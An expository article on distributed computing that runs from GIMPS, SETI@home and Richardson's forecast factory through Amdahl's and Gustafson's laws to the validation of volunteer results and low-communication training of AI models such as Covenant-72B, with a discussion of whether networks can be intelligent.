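# Distributed computing and the question of intelligence across a network

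## How work is divided among computers, and what group intelligence could mean

In distributed computing, several connected computers work on one job. Since the 1990s, scientists have used it to borrow the spare capacity of home computers. SETI@home, the best known of these projects, sent volunteers' computers small packets of radio-telescope data to search for signals from other civilisations.

The success of such projects raises an old question in a new form. Nineteenth-century writers on the "madness of crowds" described a crowd as having a mind of its own, and biologists later used similar language for ant and bee colonies. If many parts, each doing something simple, together solve a problem that none could solve alone, is the whole intelligent? That depends on how the parts work together and on which meaning of "intelligent" is used.

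### Independent and coupled subtasks

A node is a member of a network that does part of the network's work. It is usually a computer, but an ant, a person or an AI agent (a program built on a language model that acts over many steps towards a goal) can be one too. A subtask is a piece of the job small enough for one node. Many networks also have a coordinating server, a computer that assigns subtasks to nodes, sends them the data they need and collects the results.

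Volunteers in the Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search (GIMPS), which began in 1996, use their computers to look for prime numbers of the form 2^P − 1, such as 2^7 − 1 = 127. Each volunteer installs a program that contacts a central server and receives an exponent P to test. An average home computer needs about a month for a single test. The program contacts the server roughly once an hour, usually to exchange a few bytes, and can keep working without a connection in between.

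These tests are independent subtasks, so a computer can finish any one of them without a result from the others. If a volunteer switches off their machine, every other test continues. Engineers call a job that splits up this easily "embarrassingly parallel".

The steps within a single test, however, must be done in order. GIMPS's *Mathematics and Research Strategy* sets out the Lucas-Lehmer test, which the project uses to confirm a prime. The test starts with 4. Each step squares the last number, subtracts 2, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 2^P − 1. For any P above 2, 2^P − 1 is prime if and only if the remainder after P − 2 steps is 0. For P = 7 the sequence runs 4, 14, 67, 42, 111, 0, so 127 is prime. The 42 can't be calculated without the 67. With an exponent of 150 million, the test has almost 150 million steps, and a second computer could not take over the second half because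 it would have no number to start from.

Weather forecasting falls between these extremes. The work divides into coupled subtasks, so the nodes must exchange values repeatedly while the job runs. A weather model covers the globe with a grid of points, stores the pressure, temperature, wind and humidity at each, and updates these values in short time steps. *Case Study: Atmosphere Model* (Foster, 1995) teaches parallel programming with a model in which the new values at each point depend on the current values at eight horizontal neighbours and two vertical ones. If every point had its own node, the calculations for sunlight, cloud and rain would add about 30 more messages per point at every step.

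Programmers cut this traffic by giving each node a block of points. With four points to a block, the horizontal exchange falls from eight messages per node to four, and if a node holds whole vertical columns, the sunlight and cloud calculations need no messages at all. At every step, though, each node still has to wait for data from the edges of its neighbours' blocks. Uneven work makes the waiting worse. The model calculates incoming sunlight only where it is day, so nodes on the night side finish early and wait. Foster puts the loss of efficiency from such imbalances at 20 percent or more.

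The first design for a computation of this kind used people as nodes. In 1922 the British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson imagined a forecast factory. Lynch reprints the passage in full in *Richardson's Fantastic Forecast Factory*. Human "computers" sit around the walls of a vast hall painted as a map of the world, each working on one equation, or part of one, for a single region. Small illuminated signs show the latest values for neighbours to read. A man on a central pillar keeps the regions in step by shining a rosy light on those running ahead and a blue light on those lagging behind. Richardson estimated that the hall would need 64,000 people. *Richardson's Forecast-factory*, a later check of the sums, puts the number at 204,800 for the whole globe, just to compute the weather as fast as it happened. Computing it five times faster would have taken more than a million people.

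### Two limits on adding machines

Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, argued that the part of a job that must run in sequence limits how much extra processors can speed it up. About 40 percent of the instructions computers ran at the time were for "housekeeping", or managing data, which seemed to be sequential. Careful design might halve that share but was unlikely to cut it to a third of its size. Amdahl concluded that housekeeping alone would limit any parallel machine to five to seven times the speed of a sequential one.

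The 1967 paper contains no equation. What people now call Amdahl's law is a formula that others wrote down afterwards:

$$\text{speedup} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/n}$$

Here n is the number of machines and p is the fraction of the work, measured as time on one machine, that can be divided among them. Suppose a job takes 100 hours on one computer and 95 hours of that work can be divided, so p = 0.95. A hundred computers finish the divisible part in 0.95 hours, but the rest still takes 5 hours. The total is 5.95 hours, a speedup of about 16.8. Ten computers give a speedup of 6.9, and a thousand give 19.6. No number of computers can give a speedup of 20, because the job always takes more than 5 hours.

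Amdahl's formula assumes a job of fixed size, and Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, objected that people rarely use big machines that way. At Sandia National Laboratories, a machine with 1,024 processors had run three physics problems 1,016 to 1,021 times faster than one processor could. The sequential share of these programs was 0.4 to 0.8 percent, for which Amdahl's formula gives a speedup of only about 110 to 200. Researchers with a larger machine usually choose a larger problem, with a finer grid or more time steps, so the divisible part grows while the sequential part stays about the same. If 5 percent of the running time on 100 machines is sequential, Gustafson's version of the formula gives a speedup of 95.

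I think the two results are compatible, because one is about how soon a given job can finish and the other is about how much more work can be done in the same time.

Adding volunteers to GIMPS lets it test more numbers per month without speeding up the test of any one number.

The second limit is the time machines spend exchanging data, which neither formula includes. Suppose coordination adds 36 seconds to the 100-hour job for every machine used. With 100 machines, this adds an hour and reduces the speedup from 16.8 to 14.4. With 1,000 machines, it adds ten hours and the speedup is only 6.6. In this example, adding machines beyond about 100 makes the job slower.

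How soon a real system reaches that point depends on its connections. *LFRic* (Adams, Ford and colleagues, 2018), which describes the weather model that the UK Met Office was then building and had named after Richardson, lists communication between processors among the obstacles to using more of them. Those processors sit in one supercomputer, where data can pass between any two in nanoseconds. In volunteer computing, where people donate their computers' spare capacity to scientific work, a machine may connect to the internet only once a week. Delays can therefore be fifteen orders of magnitude longer than in a supercomputer, according to *The Einstein@Home search for radio pulsars and PSR J2007+2722 discovery* (Allen, Knispel and colleagues, 2013). A weather model on such a network might wait a week for each time step. Allen and colleagues therefore restrict volunteer computing to problems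 that need no communication between the volunteers' machines.

A job can look suitable and still fail that condition. Gray (2003), in *Distributed Computing Economics*, compared the price of computing with the price of sending data and concluded that a job was worth sending across the internet only if it needed roughly 100,000 instructions for each byte sent. One simulation of a crack spreading through a solid object easily met that threshold, running for more than seven processor-years with over a million instructions per byte of input and output. It still needed a tightly connected cluster because its parts exchanged so much data with one another while it ran. Gray's prices are long out of date, but the data exchanged between a job's parts still matters as much as the data sent in and out.

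The amount of traffic also depends on who may contact whom. With 100 nodes and one coordinator, there are 100 lines of communication. If every node can contact every other, there are 4,950, and the number grows roughly with the square of the group's size. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on teams of up to five AI agents, with twenty programming subtasks for each team. The median speedup was 1.36 when the researchers assigned the subtasks in advance, but 0.88, slower than a single agent, when the agents divided the work among themselves. The self-organising teams sent more messages and overwrote each other's files, but they coped better with slow members because a fast agent could pick up work that a slow one had not reached.

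### Three kinds of network

The simplest arrangement is a star, in which nodes report only to a centre. *A Framework for Enabling Distributed Applications on the Internet* (2011) uses this term for SETI@home and similar projects. The centre combines results that the nodes produced separately, for example by listing, averaging or voting. GIMPS mostly keeps a list, but its nodes' work is not quite separate. When two runs of the same Lucas-Lehmer test disagree, the project runs the test again, so one computer's error can create work for another.

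In a shared-state network, nodes repeatedly merge their results into a common record and begin the next round of work from it. For example, when many computers train one AI model, each can calculate a change to the model from its own portion of the data. The system then averages the changes, and all the computers continue from the updated model. A team of programmers editing the same collection of files is another example. Nodes affect each other through the record, which is also where faults typically occur. Mieczkowski and colleagues saw agents write to the same file at the same time, so that one agent's work silently erased another's.

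In other networks, the nodes respond to one another directly. Richardson's clerks read their neighbours' signs and calculate accordingly, and people in a discussion change their argument when they hear an objection. These nodes interact in the full sense, meaning that one node's output changes what another does next.

Many real systems mix these arrangements. In the forecast factory, neighbours interact, but a centre also sets the pace and collects the results. The arrangement still matters for claims about group minds. In a star, removing one node barely affects the others' work, so it is hard to see the nodes as parts of a single thinker. Nodes that interact avoid this difficulty, but their interaction doesn't show that they form a thinker, since the parts of an ordinary weather model also interact at every step.

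### Three questions about group intelligence

People who ask whether a group is intelligent may be asking about its performance, its agency or its experience.

Defined by performance, collective intelligence is a group's ability to solve problems better than its members could working separately. The comparison needs a stated baseline, and researchers have used several. GIMPS easily outperforms any single home computer. Its only advantage over the same computers working separately, with their owners pooling the results at the end, is that the server keeps two volunteers from testing the same number by accident.

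A group has agency if it has beliefs and aims of its own and acts on them. Philosophers call such a group a group agent. A company might qualify if it pursues a policy that none of its directors would have chosen alone, though people disagree about whether it would literally be an agent.

The question about experience is whether being the group feels like anything, over and above what each member feels.

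Richardson's factory shows that these questions are separate. If someone built it and it worked, the answer on performance would clearly be yes, because no clerk alone could finish a global forecast before the weather had passed, and clerks without their neighbours' values could not produce one at all. But this success would not give the hall an aim. Richardson and the officials are the ones who want a forecast, and if they handed out the equations for the tides instead, the hall would produce tide tables. Nor would it show that the hall feels anything. The clerks get bored and cold, but those experiences are their own, and the forecast would be the same if chips did the arithmetic instead. Anyone who thinks that the hall has a mind, or that it has none, needs some argument besides the quality of its forecasts.

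That argument often draws on two ideas. One is emergence, the appearance in a whole of an ability or pattern that no part has alone. A storm moving across Richardson's map is emergent in this sense, since no single clerk's form contains a storm. A thousand computers that test a thousand numbers in a month are a much weaker case, because one of them could do the same work in a thousand months. Emergence need not be mysterious, since a patient clerk could trace the storm back, sum by sum, to the starting values. Saying that a mind might emerge from a network therefore leaves open which arrangements of parts would produce one.

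Functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does and not by what it is made of, offers a way to fill that gap. For a functionalist, pain is whatever state injury normally causes and that leads to distress and attempts to get away. Being made of clerks with slide rules would therefore not stop a group from having a mind. But a functionalist would need more than a correct forecast to conclude that the group believes rain is coming. Such a belief combines with other beliefs and with desires to guide what the believer does, and nothing in the hall plays the part of a desire to stay dry. Some philosophers accept functionalism for beliefs but not for experience, and they could grant that a better-organised group has beliefs while denying that it feels anything.

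## SETI@home and volunteer computing

GIMPS was one of the first projects to do serious mathematics on strangers' home computers. In 1997, a year after GIMPS began, a group of programmers started distributed.net, whose volunteers broke encrypted messages by trying one key after another. That October they found a 56-bit key, one of about 72 quadrillion possibilities, and won a contest set by the security company RSA. In both projects, a server could describe a subtask in a few numbers. Delivering work was harder for SETI@home, which opened in May 1999, because each home computer needed a piece of a radio recording before it could start.

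The idea came from David Gedye, a former student of the computer scientist David Anderson at the University of California, Berkeley. Anderson and the astronomers Eric Korpela and Dan Werthimer planned the project assuming that 50,000 people would take part. EarthSky's *SETI@home takes a closer look at 100 notable signals* (2026), an edited reprint of a statement from Berkeley, reports 200,000 downloads within days and 2 million users a year later. Fewer people ran the program at any one time. *SETI@home* (Korpela, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) puts the peak at about one million active participants, after which news coverage faded and the number gradually fell.

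SETI@home volunteers originally had to install a new version of the software every time the scientists changed the analysis. In 2005 the project moved to BOINC, the Berkeley Open Infrastructure for Network Computing, which Anderson's team had begun developing in 2002. BOINC updates the scientific programs automatically and lets volunteers divide a computer's time among several projects. Anderson's paper *BOINC* (2018) estimated that a typical large project cost its scientists about $100,000 a year and provided roughly 10^15 arithmetic operations per second. Renting the same capacity from Amazon would have cost $42 million a year. Part of the saving is a cost shifted to the volunteers, who pay for the computers and the electricity.

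Folding@home, which began at Stanford University in 2000 and has its own software, simulates how proteins move. The steps of each simulation have to run in order, as in a Lucas-Lehmer test, so the project runs thousands of simulations side by side. When one computer finishes part of a simulation, the server can pass the end state to another computer as its starting point. In March 2020, as people joined to help study the new coronavirus, the network passed 10^18 operations per second, about a thousand times SETI@home's usual speed. SETI@home stopped sending out work at the end of that month.

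Anderson counted about 30 volunteer projects in 2018, with some 700,000 active devices. The total is probably lower now, since SETI@home alone still had 140,000 computers in 2020. Several projects continue on BOINC, including Rosetta@home, which calculates how proteins fold, and Einstein@Home, which searches for pulsars. Recruiting may be harder now. Korpela told the journalist Elizabeth Howell that a project like SETI@home would struggle to get attention if it started today (Howell, 2026, *China's Telescope is Double-Checking Old SETI@Home Signals*).

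### What one home computer did

SETI@home's data came mainly from the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico, a fixed dish 305 metres across. The project did not control where the telescope pointed, and recorded data while other astronomers studied their own targets. From 2006 a new instrument supplied 14 streams of data at once, two from each of seven neighbouring spots on the sky. The recorder kept a band 2.5 million hertz (cycles per second) wide from each stream, centred on 1.42 billion hertz. Hydrogen atoms emit radio waves near that frequency, so astronomers on any planet would have a reason to listen there, which makes it a good frequency for a beacon.

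Staff shipped the disks to Berkeley, where a program cut each stream into 256 narrower bands and each band into 107-second stretches of 2^20 (just over a million) samples. Each stretch was a workunit, the packet of data that the project sent to one computer to analyse. Consecutive workunits overlapped by about 20 seconds, and the longest features of interest last about 13 seconds, so each feature fell entirely inside at least one workunit.

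That overlap made the subtasks independent. In a weather model, a node has to wait for values from just beyond the edge of its block. A SETI@home computer already had a copy of any data it could need from near the edge. The overlap also duplicated some work, since nearly a fifth of each workunit repeated the one before.

The computer had to find signals that stood out from the noise, and motion makes this difficult. The received frequency depends on how the transmitter and the receiver are moving, just as a siren's pitch changes when an ambulance passes. The Earth's rotation alone can make a signal near 1.4 billion hertz drift by 0.16 hertz every second. At that rate, a steady tone would leave a one-hertz channel after about six seconds, before a telescope had collected much of its power. Astronomers can correct for the Earth's motion, but they don't know how the transmitter's planet is moving.

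The program dealt with this by trying many drift rates in turn. For each rate, it adjusted the data to cancel that drift and searched for a signal that now stayed at one frequency. Korpela and colleagues give a maximum of 123,000 rates for each workunit, between −100 and +100 hertz per second. Rates up to 50 hertz per second in either direction cover the drift a fast-spinning planet could cause. The program searched these in steps as small as 0.0009 hertz per second and used coarser steps for the more extreme rates, which might come from a satellite orbiting close to a large planet.

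The program also examined the data at 15 resolutions using the discrete Fourier transform, which calculates how much power a recording contains at each frequency. The transform needs 13.4 seconds of data to separate frequencies 0.075 hertz apart. Channels this narrow suit faint, continuous tones because they let in little noise. Transforms of less than a thousandth of a second of data give channels 1,221 hertz wide, which are poor for tones but can pick out rapid pulses. The program repeated the coarser transforms only when the drift rate had changed enough to make a difference, so it did not run all 15 at each of the 123,000 drift rates.

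The computer sent back a list of detections. The simplest kind was a spike, a single channel with at least 24 times the average noise power. The team chose that threshold so that pure noise would produce about one spike per workunit, but real data produced about seven. Other detections were regular pulses, waveforms that repeat after a short delay, and signals that brighten and fade as a fixed point in the sky would when the telescope sweeps past it.

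### Half a megabyte and two hours

Each sample in a later workunit used four bits, so the recording came to about half a megabyte, or 0.7 megabytes in the project's usual text encoding. A 56-kilobit modem of the late 1990s could download that in under two minutes. The median time to analyse a workunit on an ordinary processor under Windows was 7,746 seconds, a little over two hours. Even at a billion instructions per second, a computer would run more than ten million instructions for every byte it received. Gray calculated in 2003 that sending work across the internet became worth the cost at about a hundredth of that ratio.

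The project needed so many computers because all 14 streams together filled 3,584 workunits every 107 seconds, and one processor working at the median speed would have needed about 320 days to analyse them.

Sending out the data was a bottleneck. The team started with three desktop computers as servers and ended up with about 20. Traffic, mostly outgoing workunits, filled the laboratory's 100-megabit-per-second connection, so the project had to rent one ten times faster. The need to store the data and send it through home connections also limited SETI@home to a band of 2.5 million hertz, but volunteers' computers let it search that band very thoroughly. SERENDIP VI, a dedicated instrument at the same telescope, covered 280 million hertz but at a single resolution, and a steady signal had to be about eight times stronger to register than it did for SETI@home.

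Between 2006 and 2020, the number of active computers fell from 350,000 to 140,000, while their combined speed rose from about 100 trillion to 600 trillion operations per second. Home processors improved, and from about 2010 the project could also use graphics processors (GPUs), chips designed to draw images that can do many calculations in parallel. The most heavily used GPU version finished a workunit in about nine minutes.

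Korpela and colleagues put the project's total at roughly 6 × 10^23 operations. That would take 19 years at 10^15 operations per second, the approximate speed they give elsewhere, which fits a project that ran for almost 21 years. But steady growth between the speeds for 2006 and 2020 would give only about 1.5 × 10^23 operations over those 14 years, so either the network ran much faster for part of that time or the total is too high. The total is safest read as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

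### Checking computers that nobody supervises

SETI@home had to accept results from computers its staff could not test. Some owners ran their processors faster than the makers intended, which made the chips overheat and produce errors. Some versions of the program had bugs. A few volunteers faked results to climb the public rankings of contributors.

BOINC's basic defence is replication. The server sends each job to two unrelated computers and accepts the result if both return matching results. If the results differ, it sends the job to a third computer, and continues until enough results match or the job reaches its limit on attempts.

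When comparing results, SETI@home treated two frequencies as equal if they were within 0.1 hertz of each other, and two power readings as equal if they were within 1 percent. It could not require every digit to match because different processors and mathematical libraries round numbers slightly differently, and these differences build up over the long chain of sums in a Fourier transform.

Tolerances like these don't work for every kind of science. In many physical simulations, a tiny rounding difference grows until two correct runs give very different results. For those projects, BOINC can send both copies to computers with the same type of processor and operating system, which should give identical answers. Searches for prime numbers are vulnerable to cheating because almost every candidate is not prime. A cheat could answer "not prime" every time without doing any work and nearly always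 match an honest partner. Anderson recommends that such programs also return some numbers from the middle of the calculation, which a cheat could not guess.

Running everything twice wastes half of the donated computing power. Adaptive replication recovers most of it by tracking each computer's reliability, measured by how many of its results in a row have matched another computer's. Once the count passes a threshold, the server accepts some of the computer's results without a second copy, and the chance of a check falls as the count rises. The server never shows the computer's owner which jobs it will check. If a result doesn't match or falls outside the possible range, the computer loses its trusted status until it builds up a new run of good results. BOINC keeps separate records for each version of the program on a computer, because a machine with a working CPU may have a faulty GPU.

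In SETI@home, this reduced the overhead to a few percent. At 3 percent, for example, 1,000 workunits would need 1,030 runs instead of 2,000.

Replication catches only errors that differ between computers, so two machines with the same bug will return the same wrong answer. To find such bugs, the SETI@home team tested the program on signals with known properties. They hid artificial signals in simulated noise and beamed a radio tone at Arecibo's receiver through a hole in the dish. They also ran the program on a recording of Voyager 1's signal made at the Green Bank telescope in West Virginia, and it detected the spacecraft at the right frequency and drift rate.

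The Voyager test also exposed a weakness in how the program handled very strong signals. To keep interference from flooding the database, the program normally stopped after 8 spikes or 30 detections in total. When the team let it finish the Voyager recording, it made 1,058,290 detections. Korpela and colleagues acknowledge that a very strong signal from another civilisation could have triggered the same cut-off, and that the later analysis might then have dismissed the signal as interference.

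### From 12 billion detections to 92 candidates

By 2020 the home computers had produced about 12 billion detections. Almost all were noise or interference from sources such as radar, satellites and broadcasts. For years the team had no detailed plan for sorting them. An early program for the job would have taken years to run, and the researchers began only in 2016 to redesign it to run in about a day. *SETI@home* (Anderson, Korpela and colleagues, 2025), the companion to the paper on the home computers' work, describes the result.

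| Stage | Who or what did the work | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Search the recordings | Home computers | About 12 billion detections |
| Remove interference and group the rest | Software on central computers | About 20 million candidate groups |
| Inspect the highest-ranked groups | Experts | About 1,000 examined, roughly 200 kept |
| Choose targets for the available telescope time | The project team | 92 selected |

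The figures cover only recordings from 2006 onwards. Arecibo's new receiver was more than ten times as sensitive as the old one, so its observations replaced the earlier ones. The final analysis therefore left out the data that the million people who took part at the project's peak had worked on.

The central software first removed detections that looked like interference. A transmission from Earth can often be recognized because it appears at the same frequency while the telescope points at different parts of the sky. The software then grouped the remaining detections that could share a source, those from nearly the same spot in the sky at compatible frequencies, even if they were years apart. It scored each group by how unlikely noise was to have produced it.

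This stage needed far less arithmetic than the first but far more data in one place. A home computer processed 107 seconds of data from one narrow band, too little to show whether a detection had also turned up in another part of the sky, or at the same spot four years earlier. Once the detections were together, the project could divide the work of grouping them by area of sky. The Albert Einstein Institute in Hanover, Germany, lent the project a cluster of several thousand computers, which worked through 250,000 jobs. With 2,000 processors, one run took about 1.6 days. The researchers repeated the process hundreds of times as they improved their methods, according to Local News Matters' *UC Berkeley scientists focus on 100 radio signals* (2026).

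To test whether the software would recognise a real signal, the team added the detections that 3,000 invented transmitters, called "birdies", would have produced. Each birdie had its own power and frequency, and half also drifted in frequency at a changing rate, as a transmitter on a moving planet would. The researchers then checked how many ended up near the top of the rankings, where a person would see them. For each kind of signal, at least 80 percent of the birdies above a certain power did.

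The team also used birdies to design the scoring. They gave each group three scores, for how strong its detections were, how tightly they clustered, and how much of the observing time they covered. The researchers tried to train a neural network to combine the scores, but the weights it learned worked well for the birdies used in training and poorly for others. They settled for seven rankings, each based on a different combination of the scores, and had people examine the top of every list.

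Anderson and colleagues give two examples of what those people looked for. They rejected one high-scoring group because one of its detections had also appeared four times at almost the same frequency while the telescope was pointing elsewhere. Another group passed because its detections came whenever the telescope was following one spot and stopped as soon as it moved away. Interference is very unlikely to match the telescope's movements like this several times.

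Tests with artificial signals, called birdies, also showed how much the search could have missed. SETI@home was most sensitive to signals less than about 0.1 hertz wide, but it reached that sensitivity in only about 2 percent of the sky. Elsewhere the telescope was usually moving too fast because other astronomers were steering it, a problem that more volunteers could not have fixed.

### The follow-up in China

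After Arecibo collapsed in December 2020, the only telescope sensitive enough to check the candidates was the Five-hundred-meter Aperture Spherical Telescope (FAST) in China. Anderson and colleagues write that they will reobserve all of the roughly 200 candidates, but later explain that they received only 23 hours of dedicated time on FAST, enough for 92 candidates at about 15 minutes each. Press reports in 2026 mention 100 signals without explaining the number, which is probably 92 rounded up.

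Accounts of the progress also differ. Anderson and colleagues say the first observation was on 24 September 2022, and they had covered 80 candidates when they published in July 2025. In January 2026, EarthSky reported that the observations began in July and that astronomers had not yet analysed the data. That month, Local News Matters quoted Anderson as saying that FAST had observed half of the 100 without a hit. The paper's dates and counts are more precise and more likely to be right.

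No account mentions FAST detecting a signal again. In May 2026 Korpela told Howell that he had heard nothing from his Chinese colleagues, and he took this to mean they had nothing significant to report. This is weak evidence, because the analysis may be unfinished. Even if FAST detected none of the signals again, that would not completely rule out a transmitter. FAST scans each position only once, for 172 seconds, and a transmitter on a rotating planet could be facing away at the time.

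### Who interacted with whom

SETI@home used a star network, in which home computers connected to a central server and never received each other's results. Even when two of them analysed the same workunit, the server compared their results.

The SETI@home database lists nearly two billion workunits. A single processor of median speed would have needed close to half a million years to analyse them. The network greatly increased performance, but as with GIMPS, a single computer given that time would have produced the same results.

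The steps in SETI@home that look most like thinking were done by software on central computers, which linked blips from different years, and by people, who decided which links to follow up with a telescope. Anyone who called the whole project intelligent would have to count the central computers and the astronomers as parts of it, and then explain what the home computers contributed beyond arithmetic.

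The volunteers are a better case, because they did interact. They answered newcomers' questions on message boards and moderated arguments. Many joined teams that competed in public rankings, and some recruited relatives or bought computers with several GPUs to raise their team's rank.

Volunteers also improved the program. SETI@home published its source code, and BOINC let volunteers run versions they had built. Some rewrote the program for particular processors, and others adapted it to run on GPUs. Korpela and colleagues report that volunteers restructured many of the algorithms to make them faster and more accurate, and that the project often adopted volunteers' versions as official ones. BOINC then sent those versions to other people's computers automatically, so one volunteer's work could change the program that thousands of machines ran, though the machines still exchanged nothing with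 one another. GPU versions, which volunteers had helped to create, eventually did 86 percent of SETI@home's computing on Windows.

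## Training one AI model on scattered computers

A SETI@home computer could work on its workunit for two hours without communicating with any other machine. Training an AI model doesn't split into independent pieces like this, because each stage starts from the combined results of the previous one. But researchers have found ways to exchange those results much less often. In March 2026, the company Covenant AI presented a language model with 72 billion adjustable numbers that contributors in separate places had trained together over the internet.

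### Why the subtasks are not independent

A language model is a neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions. It takes in text and gives a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights or parameters. They start out random, so the first predictions are useless.

Training improves the weights in small steps. At each step, a computer runs a batch of text through the network and measures the error in its predictions. It then calculates the gradient, which lists, for each weight, how fast the error would rise if that weight increased slightly. Finally, it moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. The next gradient must be calculated with the new weights, so, as in a Lucas-Lehmer test, step 1,000 can't start until step 999 is finished.

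The work within one step can be divided. Ten computers can each take a tenth of the batch, and the average of their gradients is the gradient for the whole batch. But every computer needs that average before it can continue, and a gradient contains one number for every weight. Home connections are far too slow for this. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) illustrates the problem with DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion weights that took about 235,000 steps to train. At a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second, exchanging gradients would take about eight days per step, or about 5,000 years in all.

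The alternative is to let each computer train by itself and combine the results at the end, but adding their changes together can overshoot. For example, take a toy network with two weights, both 3, that outputs their sum, 6, when it should output 10. One computer fixes this by raising the first weight to 7, and another by raising the second weight to 7. Either change works alone, but together they give 14. Averaging the two changes instead raises each weight by 2, which gives 10.

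In a real network, the output of one layer feeds into the next, so weights also multiply each other, and averaging is only approximately right. Suppose the toy network multiplies its two weights, both 3, to give 9, and the target is 18. One computer doubles the first weight and the other doubles the second. Averaging sets both weights to 4.5, and the output is 20.25, which is 2.25 too high. If the target is 9.9, each computer raises its weight by only 10%, and averaging gives 9.92, which is 0.02 too high. Averaging works well while the computers' weights stay close to their shared starting values and gets worse as the weights diverge.

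Part of the work on a modern model comes close to SETI@home's pattern. After the main training, developers often have the model attempt many problems. They score the attempts automatically and adjust the weights to make the better attempts more likely. Computers can generate these attempts with weights that are two to five steps out of date, so they rarely have to wait for new ones. According to Epoch AI, the company Prime Intellect used over 800 nodes this way for its model INTELLECT-2, and generating attempts took four times as much computing as updating the weights.

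### Many steps alone, then an average

DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, is a training method that Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023. It relies on averaging but keeps the nodes from moving too far apart. One round works like this:

1. Every node starts with the same weights and its own share of the training text.
2. Each node trains alone for a fixed number of steps.
3. The node subtracts its starting weights from its final weights. The difference is its net change, which is all that it sends.
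4. The system averages the net changes.
5. It uses the average to update the starting weights, and every node begins the next round from the result.

In its simplest form, with M nodes, the update is

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} (\theta_m - \theta)$$

where θ stands for the weights at the start of the round, θ_m for node m's weights at the end, and α for how much of the average change to apply. If α is 1, the new weights are simply the average of the nodes' weights. DiLoCo's designers got much better models by adding momentum, as Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, recount. With momentum, part of the movement from earlier rounds carries over, so changes that keep pointing the same way build up.

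*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) traces periodic averaging back to 2010 and credits DiLoCo with adapting it to language models and allowing many more steps between averages. The paper also calculates how far nodes can drift apart between averages in a simplified case. The expected squared distance between two nodes is at most 2η²σ²H, where H is the number of steps each node takes between averages, η is the size of each step, and σ² measures how much gradients vary from one batch to another, so doubling H doubles the limit.

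In tests of DiLoCo, nodes could train alone for up to 500 steps with only a small loss of quality, which cuts communication by a factor of 500. But the loss grows with the number of nodes. Epoch AI estimates that going from one node to eight is like losing a third of the computing power. If the same pattern continued to 10,000 nodes, the network would need six times as much computing as a single site to produce an equally good model. SETI@home had no such loss because its subtasks were independent.

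### What the nodes of Covenant-72B sent

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 72 billion weights, trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, mostly from web pages. In each round, the nodes trained alone for 30 steps, which took 20 minutes, and then took about 70 seconds to exchange and combine their changes, so the chips spent about 94.5 percent of the time training. INTELLECT-1, an earlier model with 10 billion weights that Prime Intellect and its partners trained over the internet, had to pause for about 8.3 minutes after every 38 minutes of training.

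A full list of 72 billion changes, at 32 bits each, would fill 288 gigabytes. Covenant-72B used a method called SparseLoCo to shrink it, which cuts the list into blocks of 4,096 changes and keeps only the 64 largest in each block. It rounds each of these to 2 bits, which allows four possible values, and uses another 12 bits to record its position in the block. A block then takes 64 × 14 = 896 bits instead of 131,072, which matches the compression of more than 146 times that Lidin and colleagues report. Because the nodes also exchange changes only once every 30 steps, total traffic is over 4,000 times lower than if they sent full gradients at every step.

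Each node drops 63 of every 64 changes but keeps a record of what it did not send. It multiplies this remainder by 0.95 and adds it to the next round's changes. A small change that recurs each round therefore builds up until it is one of the 64 largest in its block, and the node sends it.

The 70 seconds are hard to reconcile with the connection speeds in the paper. A compressed update is about 2 gigabytes. At the stated limits of 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads, a node would need more than two minutes to send its own update and about ten minutes to fetch 19 others. The timing roughly fits if the speeds are actually in megabytes per second, which would make them eight times faster. In that case, contributors needed download speeds of about 4 gigabits per second, well beyond what most homes have.

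Contributors also needed expensive hardware. The project expected each to have at least eight B200s, which are Nvidia chips for data centres, and some had more. Each contributor's machines had to hold the entire model, whose weights alone take 144 gigabytes even at 16 bits each.

Reported numbers of participants differ because some describe a single round and others the whole run. The system combined at most 20 contributions per round, and an average of 16.9. An average of 24.4 contributors were sending in changes at any time, so a spare was usually ready when someone dropped out. At least 70 contributed over the whole run. The true number may be higher, because the researchers counted account numbers, which can pass from one owner to another. In *ImportAI 449*, a newsletter about AI research, Clark describes about 20 participants with some 160 chips, which is roughly right for one round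 but not for the whole run.

### Scoring work from strangers

Anyone with suitable hardware could join the run, and the project rewarded useful contributions through Bittensor, a blockchain (a shared public record that many computers maintain). This openness exposed the run to faulty machines and cheats, as it had with SETI@home. Running every job twice, as BOINC does by default, would have doubled the computing needed.

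Covenant-72B's training used a system called Gauntlet, which tests whether a node's contribution improves the model. A program called the validator measures the model's error on a small sample of text, applies one node's changes, and measures the error again. A larger drop in error earns the node a higher score. The validator tests only some of the nodes this way in each round, but it keeps a running rating for every node so that a single lucky sample has little effect. It also runs quicker checks on every node, such as whether its copy of the model is up to date.

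A participant could copy someone else's changes instead of doing the training. To catch this, the validator compares how much a node's changes improve the model on the text assigned to that node and on other text. Honest training should help most with the text the node has just trained on. If the changes help more with other text, the node gets a negative score. Before averaging, the system also rescales the contributions using their median size, so that nobody can take over the model by sending enormous numbers.

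These checks are looser than SETI@home's comparison of duplicate results. Gauntlet rewards changes that lower the error on a sample, so it could accept a change that also introduces a flaw the sample doesn't reveal.

### The same amount of arithmetic as SETI@home

Researchers usually estimate the arithmetic in a training run as 6 × parameters × tokens. For each token, each weight accounts for about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, when the network makes its prediction. Calculating the gradient takes about twice as many again. For Covenant-72B, this gives

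$$6 \times (72 \times 10^{9}) \times (1.1 \times 10^{12}) \approx 4.8 \times 10^{23}$$

SETI@home's total was roughly 6 × 10^23. This comparison is the author's own estimate, and neither project has published it. It is accurate only to an order of magnitude, partly because SETI@home's total is uncertain and partly because AI chips usually work with less precise numbers than scientific programs do.

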